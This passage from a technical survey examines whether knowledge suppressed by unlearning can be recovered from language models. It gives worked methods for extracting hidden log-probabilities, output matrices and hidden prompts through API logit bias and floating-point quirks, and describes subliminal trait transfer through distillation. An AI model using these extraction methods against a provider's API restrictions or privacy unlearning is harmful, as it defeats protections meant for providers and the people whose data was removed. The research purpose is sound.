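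For each answer token, *TULIP* uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which the token stays in first place through to the output. At that layer, it trains the hidden state to be perpendicular to the token's row in the output matrix. Kim and colleagues found that the plain logit lens was more accurate than the tuned lens at locating the point where an answer had formed. They suspect that the tuned lens's extra training lets it predict the answer before the model has finished forming it.

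After Llama-3.1-8B was trained to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, the average p-value in a comparison with a model retrained without them was 0.89 for TULIP, 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for RMU. A higher value means less detectable difference from the retrained model. Rewording the questions lowered TULIP's p-value only to 0.81, but rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered it to 0.30. On WMDP's biology questions, TULIP lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, still well above guessing. Because TULIP trains directly against what the lens measures, a low lens score afterwards would be poor evidence that the information was removed. The comparison with retraining and the reworded questions are more independent tests.

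*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) instead locates knowledge by its effect on the model's answers. Its method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps activations between them to find the components that most affect the answer. It then identifies the directions that distinguish the two kinds of question and removes the parts of those directions that don't appear to support general abilities. On Qwen3-8B, average WMDP accuracy fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to a similar level but kept only 87.4% of general performance.

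LOCUS also slowed recovery when the researchers steered the model's activations or retrained it on the target subject. Accuracy still rose substantially with enough retraining, and Das and Roy describe LOCUS as making the knowledge harder to recover, not as deleting it irreversibly.

### Who can use these readouts

All these readouts need the model's weights or activations, which an ordinary API doesn't return. Even full-logit access reveals only the scores after the last layer. Anyone can inspect the inner layers of an open-weight model, but only the developer and those it grants special access can inspect those of a closed model. Cywiński and colleagues note that external auditors testing models before release generally have to work from inputs and outputs alone.

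## How much of the distribution an API reveals

Without access to a model's inner layers, a user can find a suppressed answer only through what the API returns. Some APIs return no scores, and others return a few. Options that looked harmless have let users work out scores the provider meant to hide.

### One token at each level of access

Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and unlearning has left the right answer, a single token, with a probability of one in a million. The top token has a probability of 0.6, the 20 most likely tokens together have 0.98, and the twentieth has 0.001. The table shows what a user can learn about the right answer's token if they already have it in mind.

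| Level of access | What the user learns about the token | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, greedy decoding | Another token ranks first | Almost nothing |
| Text, sampling | Probably below 0.3%, after 1,000 draws without it | Bound |
| Log-probability of the chosen token | At most 0.4, when the top token appears | Bound |
| Top-20 access | Between 0 and 0.001 | Bound |
| Top-20 access, log-probabilities computed after a logit bias | One in a million | Exact value |
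| Logit bias and greedy text only | Its logit relative to the top token's | Value to a chosen precision |
| All log-probabilities | One in a million | Exact value |
| Full logits or weights | One in a million, and the raw logit | Exact value |

The biggest increase in how much of the distribution an API reveals is between the two kinds of top-20 access. Both return 20 numbers, but a user who can choose which tokens appear in the list can measure any token's probability.

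### What a top-k list leaves open

With true log-probabilities, the smallest visible probability, p_(k), and the hidden total together limit any hidden token u:

$$0 \le p_u \le \min\left(p_{(k)},\; 1 - \sum_{v \in A} p_v\right)$$

where A is the set of visible tokens. In the example, the upper limit is 0.001, a thousand times the true value. The lower limit is always zero, so the list can't show how far a token has fallen. It also gives the same limits for the other 99,979 hidden tokens.

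How well a top-k limit protects an answer depends on the safety intervention. IDK training can leave the answer ranked just below the refusal, where even a short list shows its exact probability. Gradient ascent can push the answer to the bottom of the distribution, which inverse greedy decoding needs and a top-k list omits.

Nie and colleagues worked out how much remains undetermined when the API returns relative scores without the constant that turns them into probabilities. Each of the V − K hidden logits can then be anything up to τ, the lowest visible one. If they are all extremely low, the hidden tokens have almost no probability. If they all equal τ, their share is

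$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

where Z_A is the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits. Nie and colleagues prove that U_K is also the largest possible total variation distance between two distributions that fit the list, meaning the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any set of tokens.

In the five-token example with A suppressed, a list of the top three tokens shows logits of 3, 2 and 1. The two hidden tokens could together have between 0 and 0.15 of the probability. With true log-probabilities for the top three, a reader could calculate that total as 0.034.

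On a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics, U_K averaged 0.908 with 20 visible tokens and 0.809 with 100. With true log-probabilities, the figure for 20 tokens is 0.176, the total probability of the hidden tokens. Both measures describe the worst case, in which that hidden probability could be anywhere in the tail. They don't measure how well someone could guess the tail from ordinary knowledge of language.

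An outsider who has the base model can narrow the range by assuming that fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than a set limit. With a limit of 1, the average fell from 0.908 to 0.492. But the assumption was often false, and even a limit of 5 was too low at 21% of the positions tested. It also restricts only increases, whereas unlearning usually lowers the forgotten answer's logit, so it wouldn't help an outsider work out how far that logit had fallen.

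These limits apply to one list at one position. They don't cover someone who sends several related queries and combines the results.

### How logit bias exposed the tail

Several APIs once let users combine queries in this way through logit bias, a setting normally used to encourage or block particular words. OpenAI's version accepted values from −100 to 100 for up to 300 tokens, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

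Suppose a token has logit z and probability p, and let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Adding b to z leaves S unchanged and raises the probability to p′. The odds before and after are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{e^{z}}{S}, \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{e^{z+b}}{S} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The bias multiplies the odds by e^b. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{p'}{e^{b} - p'\,(e^{b}-1)}$$

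If p is one in a million and e^b is one million (a bias of about 13.8), the odds rise to about 1, so p′ is about one half. The token now appears in the list, and putting 0.5 into the formula gives the original one in a million. In the five-token example, a bias of 8 raises A's probability from 0.0016 to 0.83, its value before the intervention.

Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, derives this result and extends it to k tokens per call. The extended formula is fragile in practice. With a large bias, the k tokens take nearly all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, avoid the problem by leaving the top token unbiased as a reference:

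$$\log p_i = \log p'_i - b + \log p_{\text{top}} - \log p'_{\text{top}}$$

When the API shows five tokens, each call measures four new ones, so measuring a single next-token distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 calls. OpenAI's API also gave slightly different results when the researchers repeated a query, perhaps because different machines handled it. They identified which version had produced a result by leaving a second token unbiased and measuring its gap from the top one. With four versions in use, the total rose to about 133,000 calls.

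Someone looking for one suppressed fact wouldn't need probabilities for the whole vocabulary. At four tokens per call, ranking the possible characters in one of Hu and colleagues' invented postcodes would take seven calls for each letter and three for each digit, or 30 in all. This is only an estimate of the number of calls needed, because the method also requires an interface that lets the user supply the start of the answer, and Hu and colleagues ran their audit on local models.

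*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* tested whether tighter limits would prevent such measurements. Suppose an API shows only the top token's log-probability and the only permitted bias is −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 removes 63% of its probability and slightly raises the probability of every other token, including the top one. If the lowered token had a probability of one in a million, the top token's probability rises by about 0.6 parts per million. The method works in principle, but it recovered logits to only about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 bits for the version with four tokens per call.

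Even without log-probabilities, users can measure the gap between a token's logit and the top token's if the API lets them bias logits. The gap is the smallest bias that makes greedy decoding choose the token. A simple binary search for this bias took ten queries per logit, and the best method, which tests many tokens at once, took 3.7.

OpenAI later closed the direct route by returning log-probabilities computed before the bias is applied. A bias can still change which token the model outputs, but it no longer brings hidden tokens into the list. This protects the tail only if the interface also withholds the log-probability of any output token outside the list. Otherwise, a user could force the model to output a hidden token and read its original log-probability.

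The search for a winning bias works even if the API doesn't return biased log-probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as compatible with an OpenAI interface that offers logit bias, greedy decoding and the top token's log-probability. In the example, the suppressed token starts to win at a bias of about 13.3. Dividing the top token's probability, 0.6, by e^13.3 gives the suppressed token's probability, about one in a million. Finding that bias to within 0.01 would take about 14 queries.

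### A few thousand degrees of freedom

The scores in a distribution also depend on one another, because the model computes all of them by multiplying a single hidden state by the output matrix. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens might have a hidden state of about 4,000 numbers, so all the logit vectors it can produce lie in a subspace of about 4,000 dimensions.

Suppose the model in the five-token example has a hidden state of only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its output matrix gives these logits:

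| Token | Logit | Value when h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | h₁ − 3h₂ | −3 |
| B | h₁ | 3 |
| C | h₂ | 2 |
| D | h₁ − h₂ | 1 |
| E | 2h₁ − 3h₂ | 0 |

A top-3 list shows log-probabilities of −0.44 for B, −1.44 for C and −2.44 for D. Each is the token's logit minus the same unknown constant. A user who knows the output matrix can write the logits in terms of the hidden-state values h₁ and h₂, which gives three equations with three unknowns. The solution is h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and a constant of 3.44. The logit of A is then −3, so the user can calculate that its log-probability is −6.44, even though A is suppressed and does not appear in the list.

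The calculation needs one more visible score than there are numbers in the hidden state. With a hidden size of 4,096, a list of 20 scores gives 20 equations for 4,097 unknowns. Lists for other prompts don't help, because each prompt produces a new hidden state. The low-rank structure therefore doesn't remove the uncertainty left by a short list, but it lets users obtain a full distribution with far fewer measurements when the API lets them measure tokens they choose.

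Finlayson and colleagues considered a model with a hidden size of 4,096 and an API that shows five tokens. They estimated that once a user has collected 4,096 independent full distributions, which together define the subspace, each new one takes about 800 calls instead of at least 20,000. The initial collection would have cost between $410 and $2,724, depending on how reliable the API was, or about $16,000 if the API returned no log-probabilities. Only one user would have had to pay for it, because users could share the result.

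### Extracting parameters in 2024

Counting the dimensions of the subspace reveals the hidden size, which providers often keep secret. A user collects more full distributions than the hidden size is likely to be, then uses singular value decomposition to count the independent directions in them. In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo and found between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted results would add spurious directions.

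*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published at about the same time, also recovered the output matrix. OpenAI gave the researchers permission to test five models and confirmed every size they found.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
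| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The recovered matrices were almost identical to the real ones, apart from an unknown change of coordinates in the hidden state. The researchers then deleted the data, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive.

The output matrix, which converts hidden states into token scores, is a small part of a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* identifies no immediate practical consequence of learning it. Knowledge of a particular person's postcode would have to come from the earlier layers, which neither study could recover.

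The subspace can also show that a provider has changed a model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with saved versions of Pythia-70m, a small open model. An output from one version fitted that version's subspace but not those of the versions saved just before and after it. If the scores change but the subspace doesn't, they infer that the provider has changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only part of the model. RMU and most model editing alter earlier layers and can leave the output matrix unchanged, so they would look the same as a new hidden prompt. Any full fine-tuning, including unlearning that updates every weight, would shift the subspace.

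### Low rank across prompts

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, study a similar structure across whole sequences rather than in single next-token distributions. They arrange a model's logits in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation with a candidate next token. If the table has rank d, the model's logits after any prompt are a weighted sum of its logits after d reference prompts.

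Earlier work by the same researchers used this pattern to generate a model's replies to one prompt while querying it only on unrelated prompts. The new paper proves that an algorithm can closely approximate a model with approximately low rank if it can get the full log-probabilities for any text it submits. The running time is polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. Learning from sampled text alone is believed to be intractable for some models, even at rank 2. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, produced roughly readable sentences about a baby bear and a big house.

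Real models fit the assumption only loosely. Golowich and colleagues tested OLMo2-1b on 4,000 prompts and 4,000 continuations and found that the average error of the best rank-d approximation fell roughly as d^−0.1, much more slowly than the theorem requires. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by about 37%, and halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as high.

Its guarantee is also a poor fit for suppressed answers because it limits the total variation distance between the copy and the original. A copy within 0.01 by that measure could assign any probability from zero to 1% to an answer that the original gives one time in a million. The theorem supports the idea that someone with full-logit access can reproduce a model's usual behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether the copy would rank unlikely answers in the same order.

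### What rounding gives away

Computers store logits with limited precision, and the rounding can be detected in the log-probabilities an API returns. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125. Softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit to produce log-probabilities, so the differences between the log-probabilities are still multiples of 0.125. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a constant that, when added back, gives numbers that a particular format can represent. Twenty log-probabilities from a single call were enough to distinguish four formats. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

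*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that rounding can also reveal the constant itself. In exact arithmetic, adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor which token ranks first under any bias. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, larger numbers are spaced further apart, with the gap doubling at each power of two.

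Their example uses two pairs of logits, (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875), that give identical probabilities. The user adds 2 to the first token's logit and slightly more than 4 to the second's, so the second token should narrowly win in both cases. With the first pair, both sums round to 32 because the spacing there is too coarse to record the small excess. The scores tie, and the first token wins if the software resolves ties in its favour. With the second pair, the sums are just below 32, where the finer spacing preserves the excess, so the second token wins. The user can therefore distinguish the two pairs from a single output token.

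A series of such comparisons recovers a pair of original logits exactly in at most 52 queries if the logits lie in a known range and don't vary between queries. Across 11 public models, the method succeeded for all 504 inputs that met the range condition. For the other 200, it returned a wrong value 103 times and no answer 97 times. An extended version searches several ranges and tries other tokens when the first pair fails. It recovered the right values for all 128 test inputs on each of three widely used serving programs, using about 120 calls on average.

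The researchers ran all these tests on their own servers. The logits also shifted slightly with the number of requests processed together, which a user of a busy commercial service couldn't control.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change their ranking, so knowing the constant doesn't help identify a suppressed token. The constant does matter in the case Reisizadeh and colleagues described, where a hidden state encodes information by shifting every logit equally. A user who can set logit biases and read the greedy output might be able to measure that shift.

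### Hidden prompts as a measure of the tail

The tail of the distribution could contain thousands of numbers and still carry little useful information. Researchers have tested this by trying to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the next-token probabilities that follow it.

In *Language Model Inversion*, the researchers first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and measured the effect on the next-token distribution. When the changed word was far from the end of the text, the KL divergence between the two distributions fell to almost zero, but the stored probabilities still differed in many of their bits. KL divergence depends mostly on the likely tokens, so the remaining differences were mainly in the unlikely ones.

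The researchers then trained a second model, the inverter, on about 2.3 million prompts and the distribution that Llama-2-7B produced after each. From a single distribution over 32,000 tokens, the inverter recovered 27% of new prompts word for word. It recovered 23% for the chat version, whereas an inverter that saw only the text of a reply recovered none word for word.

Recovery was poor unless the inverter saw nearly all 32,000 probabilities in the distribution. This held whether the researchers kept the highest probabilities, the lowest or a random selection, with the rest replaced by an average. The highest were the most useful, and the lowest were only slightly better than a random selection.

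This doesn't mean the information is spread across all 32,000 scores. The inverter was trained on complete distributions, so a mostly blank one was unlike its training data as well as less informative. Nazir and colleagues trained theirs on the scores of a fixed random set of tokens, 100 more than the model's hidden size, or about 4,200 for Llama-2-7B. Because of the low-rank structure, that many scores should determine all the others. Their inverter did as well as the original or slightly better using 13% of the scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 log-probabilities could replace the full 100,277.

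The smaller input made it possible to use the distributions from many steps of a reply instead of only the first. The table shows the share of prompts recovered exactly from the chat version of Llama-2.

| What the inverter sees | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Text only, using a later method | 21% |
| One full distribution | 17% to 23% |
| One distribution, about 4,200 scores | 24% |
| 16 distributions | 41% |
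| 64 distributions | 51% |

On a separate set of programming prompts, recovery reached 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain comes from the reply, since models often repeat or paraphrase what they were asked. The inverter once recovered the word "afraid" at about the point where the reply mentioned fear. The single-distribution rows are therefore a better measure of what one set of scores contains, and in those rows the advantage over text alone is small.

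System messages, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation, were much harder to recover. The inverter recovered some of the words but rarely the exact wording. Nazir and colleagues suggest that chat models' training discourages them from revealing such messages. An inverter trained on one model also worked poorly on others, and on Mistral 7B it did worse than the method that uses only text.

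### What survives in a list of 20

Neither inversion study tested an inverter trained on short lists. *What do your logits know?* ran a comparable test with images. The researchers showed vision-language models a scene of coloured shapes and asked whether it contained a certain object. They then trained simple classifiers to predict other details of the scene from the scores for the first word of the reply, which was normally "yes" or "no".

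The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns show accuracy for properties of the object in question, and the last shows the average error in counting the other objects.

| What the classifier sees | Colour | Shape | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Logits of about 500 selected tokens | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
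| The same tokens, with only the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.55 |
| Two logits, "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Guessing | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

About 500 logits revealed nearly as much about the object as the model's inner layers did. With only the top 20, classifiers lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing for colour and shape, and more for objects that the question didn't mention, but they still did well above chance. The tokens that reach the top 20 vary from image to image, so their identities are informative as well as their scores. In two of the tasks, the classifiers began to beat chance with 100 training examples and improved little after about 5,000.

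The questions often named the colour or shape, which made those properties easier to predict. But the classifiers also did better than chance on properties the question didn't mention, so some of the information came from the image.

### From prompts to suppressed knowledge

The two inversion studies and the image study measure how much the scores reveal about the model's input. That input, whether a hidden prompt or an image, shapes the hidden state from which the model computes the scores. A fact targeted by unlearning is stored in the weights instead, and it affects the scores only if the question still activates it. RMU scrambles the hidden state, so it might leave no usable trace of the fact in any score even if the weights still contain it.

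The inverter was also trained on millions of examples with known answers, which someone looking for a forgotten fact usually lacks. Even so, it often got specific names wrong. In one example, it correctly reconstructed a question about a novel's publication date and a literary prize, but replaced Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* with Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. The original probabilities didn't favour either title. A distribution can therefore reveal what kind of question a user asked without revealing the particular fact that a privacy request would concern.

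The most direct evidence on suppressed knowledge is still Hu and colleagues' audit, which used the complete scores of local models. None of the API studies repeated such an audit through a restricted interface.

Researchers could easily run that experiment with the existing test sets. They could unlearn the same records by several methods, return only the 20 highest log-probabilities, and compare recovery with recovery from a retrained model. If unlearning had pushed an answer out of the top 20, a recovery method would have to rely on indirect signs, such as which wrong answers had replaced it.

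## What soft labels pass from teacher to student

Output scores can also serve as training data for another model. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities (soft labels) instead of only the correct answers (hard labels). Developers mostly use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. If some of the teacher's knowledge has been suppressed, the student might or might not learn it, and there is evidence for both outcomes.

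### The distillation loss

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method and gave it its usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. They argued that the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers, which hard labels omit, show how it generalises. For example, an image classifier might assign only a tiny probability to a photo of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that is still many times higher than the probability it assigns to the photo being a carrot.

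To bring out such small probabilities, they divide both models' logits by a temperature T before the softmax. In its common form, the loss is the KL divergence between the two softened distributions:

$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here v_i is the teacher's logit for token i and z_i is the student's. The gradient with respect to z_i is T(q_i − p_i). Without the factor T², raising the temperature would shrink the gradients roughly as 1/T².

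Suppose the teacher is the five-token model after suppression, with logits of −3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for tokens A to E. The student matches it on B to E but gives A a logit of 0. The table shows how strongly one training example pushes A's logit down towards the teacher's value.

| Temperature | Teacher's probability for A | Student's probability for A | Push on A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
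| 2 | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.153 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.44 |

The error in A's logit is the same in every row, but the push is about 15 times as strong at a temperature of 20 as at 1. At very high temperatures, the loss approaches the squared difference between the two sets of logits (after subtracting each set's average), so an error on the lowest-ranked token adds as much to the loss as an equal error on the highest-ranked one.

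Hinton and colleagues were unsure whether a student benefits from matching the teacher's very low logits. Ordinary training barely constrains these logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also contain useful knowledge. In tests with very small students, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which suggests that ignoring the lowest logits can help. Unlearning by gradient ascent pushes the logits of particular answers very low, so the low logits of an unlearned model may be more informative than those of an ordinary one.

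### Digits that the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits using MNIST, a standard set of digit images, but removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes occurred because the constant that the network adds to the score for 3 was too low. After the researchers raised this constant by 3.5, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes.

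The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits. A low score for 3 suppressed this knowledge, and adding a constant to the logit for 3 was enough to undo the suppression. A student trained only on images of 7s and 8s classified 52.7% of all test digits correctly, and 86.8% after a similar correction. Leaving a subject out of the distillation data therefore doesn't guarantee that the student learns nothing about it.

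Threes have a common shape, though, so the student could learn a general rule. Arbitrary facts, such as a random postcode, follow no general rule, so whether soft labels can also pass them on is a separate question.

### Memorised items held out of the training data

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025, accepted for ICLR 2026), Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with randomly assigned labels, which have no pattern. They trained a teacher to memorise the label for each input, then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the inputs. They tested the student on the rest, which only the teacher had seen.

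In their language-model test, the teacher was a GPT-2 text classifier that memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. The students started from the same pretrained GPT-2 and learned from the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

| Share of sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the held-out sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
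| 80% | 65.2% |
| Random guessing | About 0.1% |

The soft label for one sequence must therefore contain information about other sequences. This is possible because the teacher stores all its associations in the same weights, and each output depends on many of those weights.

In the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes, the student can recover every label the teacher memorised from the logits for only some of the inputs. Suppose each input consists of 1,600 random numbers and the teacher has memorised labels for 2,400 inputs. The teacher has 1,600 weights, and its logit for each input is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. Each logit therefore gives the student one linear equation in the unknown weights. If the student sees the logits for 80% of the inputs, it has 1,920 equations, which is enough to solve for all 1,600 weights and reproduce the 480 labels it never saw.

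When students see 80% of the inputs, the theory predicts full recovery once there are 1.25 memorised items per weight, and in experiments Behrens and Zdeborová found that accuracy on held-out items passed 99% at about 1.26. With fewer items, the students still did better than chance. The method stops working at about two items per weight, because the teacher can no longer memorise them all.

Among networks with a hidden layer, some students memorised the soft labels they saw and did somewhat better than chance on the others. With enough data, a student could instead suddenly switch to copying the teacher's whole function, which brought its accuracy on held-out items to 100%. The GPT-2 students never did this. A large language model has billions of weights, so an outsider is unlikely to collect enough soft labels to determine them all, but the GPT-2 result shows that some information can leak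 without determining every weight.

How much of the teacher's memorised data a student learns depends on the temperature. In another test, small transformers learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around after 112. The teachers trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers stopped some of them early, when they had memorised those sums but not learned to add. At a temperature of 10, students given enough of the memorised sums correctly answered all the memorised sums held out from their own training. On sums outside the teacher's training data, they did only about as well as the teacher, so they had copied what it memorised without learning to add.

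At a temperature of 0.1, the soft labels were almost identical to hard labels, and the student's results no longer depended on which teacher produced the labels. Very high temperatures also remove the information by making the labels too uniform.

The leak also depends on the smallest values in each soft label. When Behrens and Zdeborová set these to zero, students did worse on held-out items. They suggest that the common practice of distilling only the top-k values may prevent memorised information from passing to the student.

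All these teachers would still give the memorised answer if asked, so the results show that soft labels can reveal facts nobody asked about, but not that soft labels can reveal facts a teacher has unlearned. A student that perfectly copied a teacher after unlearning would also copy the suppression.

### A skill learned from unrelated outputs

Cloud and colleagues, whose study of "subliminal learning" appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, found that a student can learn a skill from outputs unrelated to it. Their clearest demonstration also uses MNIST. The network has one output for each of the ten digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses a version of this network with three auxiliary outputs and two hidden layers of 256 units.

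In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the teacher and student started with identical random weights. The teacher learned to classify digits through training that used only its ten digit outputs and ignored the auxiliary ones. The researchers then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) stresses that the student never saw a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit scores. Even so, a student trained on three auxiliary outputs classified more than half of real digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

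The auxiliary outputs carry information about digits because they use the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. Training the teacher to classify digits changes those layers, which changes the auxiliary outputs even though they are not trained directly. The student can match the teacher's auxiliary outputs by changing its own hidden layers in a similar way. Its digit outputs start with the same weights as the teacher's, so they can then use the changed layers.

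Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise it, a single small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. The reason is easy to see for a squared-error loss. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. With a step size of η, the student's weights then change by

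$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction whenever their outputs differ, even if the input is noise. The calculation requires both models to start from θ₀. If the student started elsewhere, the difference between their outputs would mostly reflect their starting points rather than what the teacher had learned.

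The theorem covers one small step near the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment* attributes the effect over a whole training run to the student's updates, which continue to point partly in the direction that improves digit classification. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that as the teacher moved further from the shared start, the student's accuracy first rose, because a better-trained teacher had more to pass on, and then fell once the teacher's weights were too far away. This is a reason for caution in applying these results to large models, whose training moves their weights a long way.

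### Competing explanations in language models

The better-known version of subliminal learning uses text instead of soft labels. For example, researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that isn't a number, then fine-tune a student that starts from the same model on the sequences. The student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Papers published in 2026 offer several explanations for this effect.

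One is that log-probabilities have a nearly linear structure. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, write the log-probability of a response r to a prompt p under a system prompt s as approximately

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(s), \phi(p, r) \rangle$$

where ψ(s) is a short vector for the system prompt and φ(p, r) is one for the exchange. This is the kind of low-rank structure that Golowich, Liu and Shetty found in logits across prompts. The owl prompt moves ψ in some direction, and the teacher's number sequences tend to be those that this shift makes more likely. Training on them moves the student's own ψ the same way, which also raises the probability of answering "owl".

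Individual examples predicted the student's movement along this direction poorly, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers grouped examples by how much the biased prompt favoured them and trained for 200 steps on each group, the correlations rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. The signal in each example is therefore weak, but it accumulates when the student trains on many similar examples.

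The same linear picture suggests a way to choose data that passes on a trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) start with ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers and keep the pairs whose preferred answer gains most from a chosen system prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that training on the selected pairs strengthens the trait more than training on random pairs. These effects transfer to different student models, but the number-sequence effect mostly doesn't. The selected answers are ordinary text, so they may contain faint hints of the trait that any model can learn from.

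In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instead explain the effect with a steering vector, a direction in a model's hidden states that changes its behaviour when added to them. They found that the teacher's system prompt acts largely like such a vector and that the student learns a similar one. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Resetting the student's hidden states along the vector it had learned removed more than half of the learned behaviour. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would also explain why the effect rarely transfers between different models. But they developed this account for language models, so it doesn't directly cover the MNIST experiment.

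*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning in language models depends on how the student is fine-tuned. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small matrix that is added to the frozen weights. The matrix's rank limits how complicated the change can be. In one set of tests, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. It also nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, with the rate falling from 50.4% to 12.9%.

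These explanations are partly compatible. The linear structure describes which data carry a trait, the steering vector describes what the student learns, and the rank of the update affects whether the student learns it. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only under low-rank training. But "artifact" doesn't fit the MNIST experiment, which trains the whole network. The effect also occurs in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

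For suppressed knowledge, the precision of the transfer matters at least as much as its cause, because a postcode close to the right one is still wrong. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students both on sampled text and on the teacher's full distribution over possible numbers, in one of the few tests to use soft labels. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of some other trait rose more than that of the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald, which would still give some information about the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly concludes that students imitate their teachers' individual activations and not their broad meaning.

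### Distillation after unlearning

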